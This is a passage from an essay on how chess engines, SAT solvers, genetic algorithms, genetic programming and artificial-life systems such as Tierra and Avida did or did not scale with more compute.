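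The supercomputers searched about seven ply (single player's turns) ahead, and even with alpha–beta pruning each further ply took about five times as much compute. Belle was 32 times faster, so it should have searched about 2.2 ply deeper (log 32 / log 5). In practice it reached eight or nine ply.

Ken Thompson measured what this extra depth was worth by having Belle play against itself. In each match of 20 games, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. If the stronger player scores a share s of the points, the difference between their Elo ratings is

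D = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

This gives 241 points for the fourth ply and 168 for the fifth, though 20 games are too few for precise figures. He then ran a larger series in which versions searching four to nine ply all played one another. The results fitted a rule of thumb among chess programmers that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 points. If one more ply takes 5.5 times as much compute, that is about 2.5 doublings, or roughly 250 points per ply. The gain per ply shrank above a rating of 2000.

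In the early 1980s Ken Thompson estimated, from a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that a program searching 12 or 13 ply would compete for the world chess title. IBM's Deep Blue searched roughly 12 ply, with some lines going much deeper, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions a second. One of its predecessors examined 750,000 and had a rating of 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. Thompson's forecast was very good, although a six-game match is a small sample and Deep Blue also had a much more elaborate evaluation function than Thompson's own program, Belle.

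Chess programs on ordinary computers also improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose roughly in a straight line. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came partly from new hardware.

### Old chess programs on new computers

Such lists mix two causes, because the programs and the computers improved together. One way to separate them is to slow down a modern program. hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, by repeatedly halving the number of positions it could examine per move:

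| Positions per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 8.7 million | 3288 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving lowers the rating by 14 points and the last lowers it by 335. The same program can therefore appear to scale very well or hardly at all, depending on where on the curve it is measured. The experiment also corrects the same writer's earlier estimate that Stockfish 8 could match Kasparov on a personal computer from 1994. Based on directly measured speeds, the program needs a computer from 1997. Chess programs written for the personal computers of their own day reached that level only around 2006.

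In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) pointed out a third cause of progress in chess engines besides better programs and bigger computers. Developers adapt their programs to the computers they have, so a new program may be at its best only on a new machine. He proposed testing the new program on the old computer and the old program on the new one.

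hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the second test with Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s. Its rating had been 2415 on a Pentium computer of its own time. On a modern machine it had about 200 times as much compute, and it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and lost all the rest. That implies a rating of about 2689, so the extra compute had added 274 points. The full gap between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish 13 on a new one was 1,215 points, which puts the hardware's share at 23%.

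Rebel gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in compute, about half the 242 points that Thompson, Ge and Manso found across successive programs. At least for Rebel, the trend across programs therefore greatly overstates how much a single program gains from more compute.

The hardware's share falls over longer periods, because an old program gains less from each further doubling of compute. hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The computers of 2021 were eight times faster, which closed half of the 379-point gap between the two programs. A compute ratio describes the gap between programs more directly. Stockfish 13 needed 20,000 positions per move to play as well as Rebel did with 16 million, a factor of 800.

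Stockfish 13 scores positions with a small neural network, so some of its advantage came from machine learning. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025) discusses a match without this complication, between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish from before the neural network was added. Both ran on the same hardware, and Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much time. Fifteen years of better search and evaluation had improved play more than a thousandfold increase in compute did.

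### SAT solvers

A satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, consists of a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true, or to prove that no setting works. Many practical problems, such as checking the design of a chip, can take this form. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all is impractical beyond a few dozen variables.

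Until the 1990s most complete solvers used a method called DPLL, after the initials of its four inventors. It sets one variable, works out which other values this forces, then sets another. When a clause becomes false, it goes back and tries the other value for its latest choice.

In the late 1990s, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) replaced DPLL. When a CDCL solver hits a dead end, it finds the assignments that caused it and adds a clause that rules them out. Suppose the clauses include "not-A or B", "not-A or C" and "not-B or not-C". Setting A to true forces B and C to be true, which makes the third clause false. The solver adds the clause "not-A" and never sets A to true again. A DPLL solver that had first set 20 unrelated variables could hit the same dead end once for each of their 2²⁰ (about a million) settings.

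Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the two-way experiment on these programs. They took three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 and ran each on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. There were 200 test problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. These are the average numbers solved:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
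| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Upgrading only the computer adds 27 solved problems, upgrading only the solvers adds 41, and upgrading both adds 138. About half of that last gain appears only when new solvers run on new computers, which fits Christiano's point about adaptation. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, but warn that the balance might differ on other test problems. They took theirs largely from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and chose a set that modern solvers found challenging but mostly solvable.

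Individual programs varied widely around these averages. The solver siege solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp solved 73 and 76. The clearest comparison uses solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. His basic DPLL solver solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, despite 20 years of hardware progress, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Simplifying the problems beforehand raised DPLL's score on the new computer to 45.

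### Why search paid off in chess and SAT

Chess and SAT have exact rules, so the last move in a 12-ply chess search is as certain to be legal as the first. Rules about everyday life have exceptions, so errors accumulate over a chain of reasoning. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step chain is right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A faster computer can build longer chains from such rules, but their conclusions are less reliable.

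The search programs that scaled also have a fast and correct test of success. To check a proposed solution to a SAT problem, a computer reads through the clauses once. When DEC tested XCON in 1979, six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the next 48, while XCON took a few minutes per order. AM had only its own estimates of what was interesting, and no test could show that those estimates were right.

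A quick test also speeds up work on the programs themselves. Stockfish's developers can test a change by playing thousands of fast games between the new version and the old one, and keep the change if the new version wins more often. Cyc's developers had no comparable test for common sense. Proof checkers, which verify every step of a mathematical proof, later provided such a test for language models.

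For a program to scale, the extra search also has to make progress. Knuth's DPLL solver had exact rules and a fast test, but they were not enough. In chess, each additional ply makes a program play better even though the search never reaches the end of the game. In SAT, half a solution doesn't count, but with clause learning each dead end can rule out a large part of the remaining search. How much depends on the problem. Glucose, one of the modern solvers in the time-leap study, solved almost all of a collection of test problems from 1992–93 in less than a second each. It still could not solve several large parity problems within 15 minutes. These problems involve whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Flipping any one variable in the group changes the answer, so a partial setting gives almost no information about how to set the rest.

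## 1975–2005: genetic algorithms and genetic programming

Expert systems and Cyc could improve only as fast as people wrote down knowledge for them, but a genetic algorithm needs little more than a way to score candidates. As Koza (2010) recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Alan Turing suggested an evolutionary search for intelligent programs as early as 1948, though he did not think of using a population or recombination. John Holland of the University of Michigan used both in the genetic algorithms of his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He also argued mathematically that these algorithms could handle very large problems. In the 1990s John Koza's group at Stanford began to evolve circuits that matched patented designs, and the evolved designs became more impressive as the group's computers became faster.

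### The schema theorem

Holland's argument concerns templates he called schemas. For strings of six bits, the schema 1\*10\*1 covers every string with a 1 in the first, third and sixth positions, a 0 in the fourth, and either bit where there is an asterisk. Every string of l bits matches 2^l schemas, because each position can hold either the string's own bit or an asterisk. Testing one 64-bit string therefore gives a little evidence about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ schemas. Holland called this implicit parallelism. If selection could sort good schemas from bad ones at close to that rate, a genetic algorithm would make progress against the combinatorial explosion. More compute would also be easy to use, since separate processors can test separate candidates.

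The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many copies of a schema the next generation will contain:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H) / f̄) · (1 − p)

p = p_c · δ(H) / (l − 1) + p_m · o(H)

- H is the schema, and m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it. E stands for the expected value.
- f(H) is the average fitness of the matching strings, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population.
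- p is an upper limit on the chance that recombination or mutation destroys the schema.
- p_c is the probability that a pair of parents recombines, and p_m is the probability that any given bit mutates.
- δ(H) is the distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions, and o(H) is the number of fixed positions.
- l is the length of the string.

Suppose eight adjacent bits in a 64-bit string raise fitness to 20% above average, with a crossover rate of p_c = 0.7 and a mutation rate of p_m = 0.005 per bit. The schema theorem's bound on the probability of disruption is then p = 0.7 × 7/63 + 0.005 × 8 ≈ 0.12, and 100 copies become at least 106 on average in the next generation. If the same eight bits are scattered from one end of the string to the other, p rises to 0.74 and the theorem guarantees an average of only 31 copies. Short schemas with few fixed bits are therefore the most likely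 to spread.

The building-block hypothesis holds that a genetic algorithm works well because it finds short, fit schemas and recombines them into longer, even fitter ones. If that were generally true, a large problem would break up into small ones that the algorithm could solve in parallel.

But the theorem covers only one generation, and its guarantee weakens as a schema spreads. In the example, suppose every string with the eight bits has a fitness of 1.2 and every other string has a fitness of 1. The average fitness rises as the schema spreads, so the schema's advantage shrinks. Once about 29% of the population has the schema, the theorem no longer guarantees growth. It also doesn't imply that two good schemas will be good together, or that the population will ever contain anything better than it does now. And the theorem is true for every fitness function, including ones on which genetic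 algorithms do badly, so it can't explain why they do well on others.

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, noted that researchers still usually treated the schema theorem as the explanation for how genetic algorithms work, although several others had already disputed this. He proposed measuring how the fitness of offspring depends on the fitness of their parents, which relates more closely to progress because progress comes from offspring that are better than their parents.

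### The Royal Road experiments

In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself tested the building-block hypothesis on a problem they had designed to suit it. They explained in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that there was little theory about which fitness landscapes genetic algorithms succeed on. Their simplest landscape, R1, uses 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s adds 8 to the fitness, and any other block adds nothing. The best string is all 1s, with a fitness of 64. Recombination should be ideal here, since one parent can supply some finished blocks and the other can supply the rest.

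They compared the genetic algorithm with several hill climbers, which work on one string at a time. The simplest was random-mutation hill climbing:

1. Start with a random string.
2. Flip one randomly chosen bit.
3. Keep the change if fitness is the same or higher, otherwise undo it. Go back to step 2.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, report the average number of fitness evaluations over 200 runs:

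| Method | Evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Two hill climbers that accept only improvements | Not found within 256,000 |

The genetic algorithm needed ten times as many evaluations as random-mutation hill climbing. The two other hill climbers failed because a block with seven correct bits scores no better than a block with none, so most single changes don't affect fitness. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts such changes, so it can keep changing bits until it completes a block.

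The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its fitness jumps and its descendants spread through the population. Any 0s elsewhere in that string spread too, especially those close to the finished block, because recombination rarely separates neighboring bits. Soon almost every string has the same wrong bits in the same places. Recombination can't supply a 1 that neither parent has, so only mutation can introduce it.

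Mitchell and colleagues then calculated that random-mutation hill climbing takes about 2^K · N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) evaluations to find N blocks of K bits each. Replacing 2^K with the exact time for a single block, 301 evaluations, gives about 6,550 for R1, close to the measured figure. An idealized genetic algorithm that recognizes each finished block at once and never loses one would take about 2^K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or roughly 700. Nobody could use it in practice, because they would have to know the blocks in advance.

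Even this ideal algorithm scales poorly as blocks get longer. It is N times faster than the hill climber, which helps when there are many blocks. But both formulas contain 2^K, so the time to find a block still doubles with each bit added to it.

The genetic algorithm did better on R4, a later version of the landscape. R4 uses 128-bit strings and gives small rewards for reaching successive levels: one finished block, then a particular pair of blocks, then a group of four, then a group of eight. The small rewards weaken selection, which reduces hitchhiking. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third about twice as often, but neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Part of the genetic algorithm's advantage probably came from how R4 scores scattered blocks. A string with five scattered blocks scores no more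 than a string with one, so a hill climber can lose finished blocks without penalty, whereas a population can preserve different blocks in different strings.

Mitchell and Forrest concluded in *Fitness Landscapes* that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to identify the problems on which a genetic algorithm would do well. A successful run needs selection strong enough to preserve good building blocks but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking, and enough mutation to maintain variety without destroying what the algorithm has found. More compute allows a larger population, which helps, but it doesn't set the right levels of selection and mutation.

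### Why the no-free-lunch theorem is not the explanation

Some writers attribute such disappointments to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem applies to any search method that tests candidates from a finite set and never tests the same one twice. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning fitness values to the candidates, every sequence of m values is equally likely to result from the first m tests, whichever method is used.

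For example, if three candidates each have fitness 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of fitness. If the first candidate tested has fitness 1, four of the eight remain possible. Each untested candidate has fitness 1 in two of those four and fitness 0 in the other two, so the first result doesn't help in choosing which candidate to test next.

The no free lunch theorem applies equally to hill climbing, SAT solvers and neural network training, so it can't explain why some of these methods scaled and others didn't. It also averages over all possible fitness functions, almost all of which are random noise. Writing down a typical yes-or-no fitness function for 64-bit strings would take a table of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, or more than two exabytes, whereas the Royal Road function R1 can be described in two sentences. The genetic algorithm lost on R1 because of hitchhiking, a defect in how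 it searched that landscape.

### Koza's inventions and the compute behind them

Genetic programming, which evolves programs and designs instead of fixed-length strings, has the strongest claim to have scaled. In his 1992 book, Koza argued that virtually every problem in AI amounts to a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming could carry out that search. He judged results by whether they were "human-competitive", meaning that they met any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, being publishable as a new scientific result, or holding their own in a competition against people or human-written programs.

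By 2010 Koza had counted 76 such results, in fields from quantum computing to software repair. His own group produced 28 of them by 2002, on a series of ever faster computers:

| Computer | Years | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results on one-dimensional data |
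| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Matching 20th-century patents |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits with their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Matching 21st-century patents |

On the last machine, one run of almost 29 days, about nine times longer than usual, produced two new inventions for controlling industrial equipment. They received a US patent. Counting this longer run, the available compute had grown about 130,000-fold.

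This progression is evidence that genetic programming could use more compute, but it isn't a scaling curve, because both the problems and the methods changed from row to row. For example, from 1996 the group grew each circuit from a simple starting circuit, often with a single modifiable wire, and allowed evolution to reuse parts of a design. Nobody reran the early problems on the later machines with everything else unchanged, or gave a rival method the same compute. The standard for being human-competitive also varied a lot. One result matched a filter that George Campbell patented in 1917, and another was a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34.

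The number of human-competitive results grew much more slowly than compute. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 ICMLA abstract, put the total at 36, or about four a year since the first in 1994. Another 40 followed by 2010, or almost six a year. Compute that doubled every 18 months would have grown 25-fold over those seven years. The later results may have been more difficult, and the list includes only those Koza knew about, but he had expected faster computers to bring an increasing flow of results.

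An annual prize for human-competitive results, nicknamed the Humies, still attracts genetic programming work. The GP Bibliography (2026) lists five genetic programming finalists for 2026. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, uses a language model to make its mutations.

### What people supplied

In each project, people had to choose the components that evolution could use. For circuits, these were parts such as transistors and capacitors, and standard ways of connecting them. For lenses, the main component was an operation that added a surface of a given curvature and a material such as glass or air. Koza considers these choices modest. Engineers already described their designs this way, and his group put no optical theory or design rules into the lens representation.

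The simulators that scored candidate designs contained the theory of each field. To score a lens, a program must trace light through it, and people had already written such programs using the laws of optics. The same was true of circuits and antennas. For most of the 76 results, these simulators used most of the computer time. Like chess programs and SAT solvers, evolution therefore had an exact and automatic test of success, and people had to write that test only once for each field.

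These fields also rewarded partial solutions. For Campbell's filter, the best circuit in the first random generation had a single capacitor that diverted some of the signal to ground, so it worked as a filter, though poorly. Evolution ended with a ladder of seven sections, each containing such a capacitor and a coil. Another run began with one crude lens and ended with a system of four. Koza explains that good designs with many parts almost never appear at random, because all the parts have to fit together. Evolution had to be able to add parts one at a time and improve the design at almost every step.

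The group set out to evolve designs that matched six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. In each set, only one evolved design was close enough to infringe the patent. The other ten met the requirements in a different way, so the representation had not simply forced evolution toward the known answer.

### Fragile programs and bloat

Most programs don't improve so gradually. One of Koza's standard test problems is to rediscover the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² from a table of its values. An exact answer is (x³ − x) · (x³ − x), which fits into a tree of 15 symbols. Changing one minus sign to a plus moves the result at x = 0.5 from 0.14 to −0.23, an error more than twice as large as the formula's range for x between −1 and 1. Minsky had noticed the same fragility in the instructions of Friedberg's learning machine. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites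 several studies in which mutation and recombination lowered offspring's fitness more often than they raised it, and many recombinations had no effect.

Because of this fragility, selection favors programs that are hard to damage. If a program has 100 working instructions and 100 useless ones, a random change hits working code half the time. If it has the same 100 working instructions and 9,900 useless ones, a random change hits working code only 1% of the time. The longer program's offspring are therefore much more likely to remain as fit as their parent, so useless code accumulates, which researchers call bloat. Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grow in proportion to the strength of selection, and that bloat disappears if selection ignores fitness. Useless code reduces the chance of a helpful change as much as that of a harmful one.

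Bloat also uses compute directly, because longer programs take longer to run. In experiments on the polynomial, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, found that program size grew as the number of generations raised to a power of 1.1 to 1.9. If that continued, the exponent for total compute would be 2.1 to 2.9. A million times more compute would then allow only about 120 to 720 times as many generations.

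### Information disappears in deep programs

There is another reason why changes have no effect, and it applies even to code that looks useful. William Langdon of University College London studied it in programs built from AND, OR and their negations. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, measured how much information passes through each operation. His test problem had six input bits and therefore 64 possible inputs. Over these cases, one input bit carries 64 bits of information, since it is 1 in half of them and 0 in the other half. The AND of two different inputs is 1 in only a quarter of the cases. Its information content is

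−64 · (¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 52 bits

No operation can output more information than it receives, and most output less. A long chain of operations can lose all of it, so that the output is the same for all 64 inputs. Nothing below the operation that produces this constant output can affect the program's answer.

Langdon ran evolution on this problem for up to 100,000 generations, and some trees grew to more than 100 million symbols. In a typical run, whose trees reached a million symbols, an average of only about 500 affected the result. These formed a small core around the root, where the tree gives its answer, and the core hardly changed over long periods. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached perfect fitness, 99.6% of recombinations changed only code underneath a constant, and nearly all of the resulting offspring still had perfect fitness.

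The trees didn't develop reusable building blocks either. For thousands of generations, the average tree contained about one complete solution, so recombination had almost no chance of copying a working solution as a unit. This is evidence against the building-block hypothesis, at least for this kind of program.

### A million generations

The six-bit problem has only 65 possible fitness values, so evolution soon had nothing left to improve. The polynomial allows endless small gains. Langdon and Banzhaf evolved formulas for it on a single server that performed up to 139 billion program operations a second. They scored each formula by its average error at 48 points and let the trees grow until they hit a size limit or ran out of memory:

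| Population | Runs | Longest run (generations) | Largest tree (symbols) | Runs within 0.01 at all 48 points | Range of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 15 million | 9 | 0.000000001 to 0.0007 |
| 500 | 6 | 111,582 | 400 million | 3 | 0.0001 to 0.034 |
| 48 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 397 million | 0 | 0.003 to 0.047 |

With the largest population, evolution kept finding better formulas for thousands of generations. Most of these runs made more than a thousand separate improvements, which tended to get smaller over time.

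Running more generations did not make up for a small population. Four of the smallest populations ran for a million generations and tested 48 million candidates each, but they did far worse than the populations of 4,000, which tested fewer than 40 million each. In one of the small populations, a formula that returned 0.077 for every x took over after 19 generations and remained the best for the rest of the run. Earlier formulas had matched more of the points, but they died out because their average error was larger than the constant's.

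These are modest gains for so much computation. The exact answer needs 15 symbols, and anyone who knows that it is a sixth-degree polynomial can find it by solving seven linear equations. But Langdon and Banzhaf wanted to know whether artificial evolution would keep improving for as long as Richard Lenski's bacteria, which were still adapting after 70,000 generations in the laboratory.

The program in Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, achieved the equivalent of 1.1 trillion operations a second by skipping tests whose results it could determine in advance. Some of the trees it evolved had more than two billion symbols and were 20,000 levels deep. Improvement continued, but the depth of the trees limited it.

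*Evolving Open Complexity* (Langdon, 2021) attributes genetic programming's difficulty in scaling to information loss in deep trees. A change deep in a tree has to pass through a long chain of operations to reach the root, and each operation can lose some of the information about it. If none arrives, the change has no effect on fitness, so selection can't distinguish good changes from bad ones and evolution becomes a random walk. Changes near the root do affect the answer, but very few of a huge tree's symbols are there. Faster computers allow bigger trees, but selection can act on a smaller share of the changes in them, which partly offsets the benefit of the extra speed.

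Langdon proposes building large systems from many small programs placed side by side, so that most changes happen within 10 to 100 levels of the point where fitness is measured. His illustration has 1,300 programs with an average height of about nine levels. The design is a plausible sketch, but he did not report evolving any large system this way.

His most recent experiments use linear genetic programming, in which a program is a list of instructions rather than a tree, and the instructions operate on a few storage locations. Langdon introduced the experiments in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (2025) and analyzed them in more detail in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026). The task is to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. In 100,000 generations the programs grew to as many as four million instructions, and evolution typically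 still found hundreds of improvements late in a run. Mutation and recombination again had little effect on long, fit programs. But almost all of the instructions in these programs only shuffled information between storage locations without losing any, so the information loss in them must occur at relatively few instructions.

### Where these methods still win

According to Koza, genetic programming does best when nobody knows what shape the solution should have, an approximate answer is good enough, small improvements are valuable and a good simulator exists. Antenna design meets all these conditions. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Each candidate was a set of step-by-step instructions for bending and branching a wire, and a simulator calculated how well the resulting antenna would work. Analog circuits suit the method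 for similar reasons, since a designer has to choose both the layout and the component values, and these choices affect one another.

The other lasting niche is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. A neural network may fit the same data well, but a scientist can read and check a short formula. Researchers have also found a way to limit how much a mutation changes a formula's predictions. In geometric semantic genetic programming, a mutation leaves the parent formula intact and adds a small multiple of the difference between two random formulas. If that difference is never larger than 1 and the multiple is 0.1, no prediction changes by more than 0.1. The fitness landscape then has a single peak, which small steps can reach.

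The drawback is more bloat, because every child contains its whole parent plus two further formulas. A method called SLIM also allows mutations that remove earlier additions. Lachlan Stewart presented improvements to SLIM at EvoStar (2026), a conference on evolutionary computation, that were meant to improve learning and make formulas more compact. Bloat is especially harmful in symbolic regression, since a formula with thousands of terms is no easier to understand than a neural network.

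## 1990–2005: digital ecosystems and attempts to evolve a brain

Koza's group gave evolution a goal, such as matching a patented filter, and stopped when a design met it. In the 1990s other researchers set no goal. They filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs and hoped that competition would make the programs more and more complex, as it had with life on Earth. Hugo de Garis, working in Japan, also set goals, but he wanted to evolve tens of thousands of small neural networks and wire them together into an artificial brain.

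### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that selection by a fixed fitness measure could never be as creative as natural selection. In his system, Tierra, a program succeeds simply by leaving copies. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions and starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which works like this:

1. Find your own beginning and end, and calculate your length.
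2. Reserve a block of memory of that length.
3. Copy yourself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. Release the copy, which starts to run as a separate program. Go back to step 2.

Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Copying introduces random errors. Once memory is 80% full, Tierra deletes old programs and those that make many errors. A program can write only in its own memory, but it can run instructions in other programs' memory.

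Ray knew that a random change ruins almost any program in ordinary machine code. So he gave Tierra only 32 instructions and had jumps go to the nearest matching pattern of instructions rather than to a numbered address.

Ray designed none of the parasites, defenses or cheaters that evolved. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One arose when a mutation made a program identify its middle as its end. Its offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, so they used their neighbors' routine. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and parasites of 51 instructions overcame that resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to their relatives, until cheaters of 27 instructions invaded them.

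The changes became rarer over longer runs. When processor time was proportional to length, so that short programs had no advantage, typical program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and stayed there. The longest of these runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions, which took Ray's larger computers about two days.

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, tested whether the longer programs were also more complex. His measure amounts to

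C = l − log₃₂ n

where l is a program's length and n is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything, n is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60. In a run of six billion instructions, programs grew to as many as 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The original program had a complexity of 70, while one with 397 instructions, which appeared after 3.3 billion, had a complexity of 34. Most of its length was padding, much like the bloat in genetic programming.

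### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida is a similar system in which programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how programs evolve to perform a function called EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs a 0 only if both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move data, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

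Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. In 50 populations, the team rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. Performing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 360 populations, the team left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded. EQU still evolved in 124 of them, and none of the simpler functions proved essential.

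The team then rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none of 50 populations. These populations tested more programs than the earlier ones, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. That is less than twice as many, so the result can't show what a million times more compute would have done. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without the smaller rewards, selection had nothing to guide it toward the ones that perform EQU.

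"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" (2003) traces one successful lineage of Avida programs, mutation by mutation, to a program that could compute EQU (bitwise equality). EQU appeared at the 111th change and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The change just before it had cut fitness by more than half, but EQU did not work without it. A hill climber that accepts only improvements would have rejected that change.

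The lineage ended with a program that performed all nine functions that Avida rewarded. To reward anything further, people would have had to add more functions, just as they had to add rules to an expert system.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, had similar limits. Sims used a physics simulation to evolve both their bodies, made of jointed blocks, and the neural networks that controlled them. Some swam or walked in lifelike ways, and others competed for a cube. But he chose the tasks, and each had a smooth score such as distance traveled.

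### What open-ended evolution means and how to measure it

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of organisms. Some also require that the most complex organisms become more complex over time.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test. It gives every component of a system, such as a genotype or a family of species, a counter aᵢ that rises by one for each time step the component exists. Three statistics follow from the counters:

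- Diversity, D, is the number of components that exist now.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters, Σ aᵢ. Dividing it by D gives the mean activity.
- New activity measures how many components have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

To determine how long a component must last to count as evidence of selection, the researchers run a "shadow" of the system, in which births and deaths happen at the same times but parents are chosen at random. A component that lasts longer than chance alone would explain, judging by the shadow, probably survived because of selection. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and total activity keeps growing.

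The fossil record passed this test, but Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, failed it. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* cites similar findings for systems like Tierra.

The test was too easy. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that passed it but were so unimpressive that he concluded open-endedness must involve more. Alastair Channon's Geb, a more interesting system, also passed. Geb is a flat world of agents whose neural networks evolve without a fitness function, and its agents learned to follow, fight, flee and mimic one another. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon reports that Geb also passed a stricter version of the test, which regularly resets the shadow to match the real population.

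A general test for open-endedness may not be possible. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a shared world for agents run by language models, points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to count, but an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

### Why novelty runs out

One explanation is that these systems had too little compute. Channon tested this in Geb by raising the maximum population from 100 to 6,400 and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. The runs took years and involved billions of reproductions each. He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that helped build its neural network.

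When he raised only one limit, complexity leveled off. When he raised both, it kept increasing, roughly as

complexity ≈ a + b · log(min(P, N))

where P is the maximum population, N is the maximum number of neurons, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of both limits therefore adds the same small amount. If the cost of a time step is proportional to the number of agents times the size of their networks, each doubling also quadruples the cost, and a million times more compute pays for only ten doublings.

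*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) reasonably cites Channon's work as evidence that a lack of compute is part of what limits artificial life, but the same experiment shows that extra compute is wasted if the agents have no room to grow. Chess programs also needed exponentially more compute for steady gains. Those gains had a clear value because a few hundred rating points decide matches, whereas it is far from clear how much a few extra genes matter.

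Tierra's representation limited it because longer programs were harder to copy accurately. Programs could grow, and under selection for size one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. But Ray set the error rate per instruction, at about one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so a program of 80 instructions averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, while one of 1,400 averages 0.6 to 1.4. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and he suspected that such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. Longer programs also leave room for fewer individuals, since memory that holds 750 programs of 80 instructions holds only 75 of 800.

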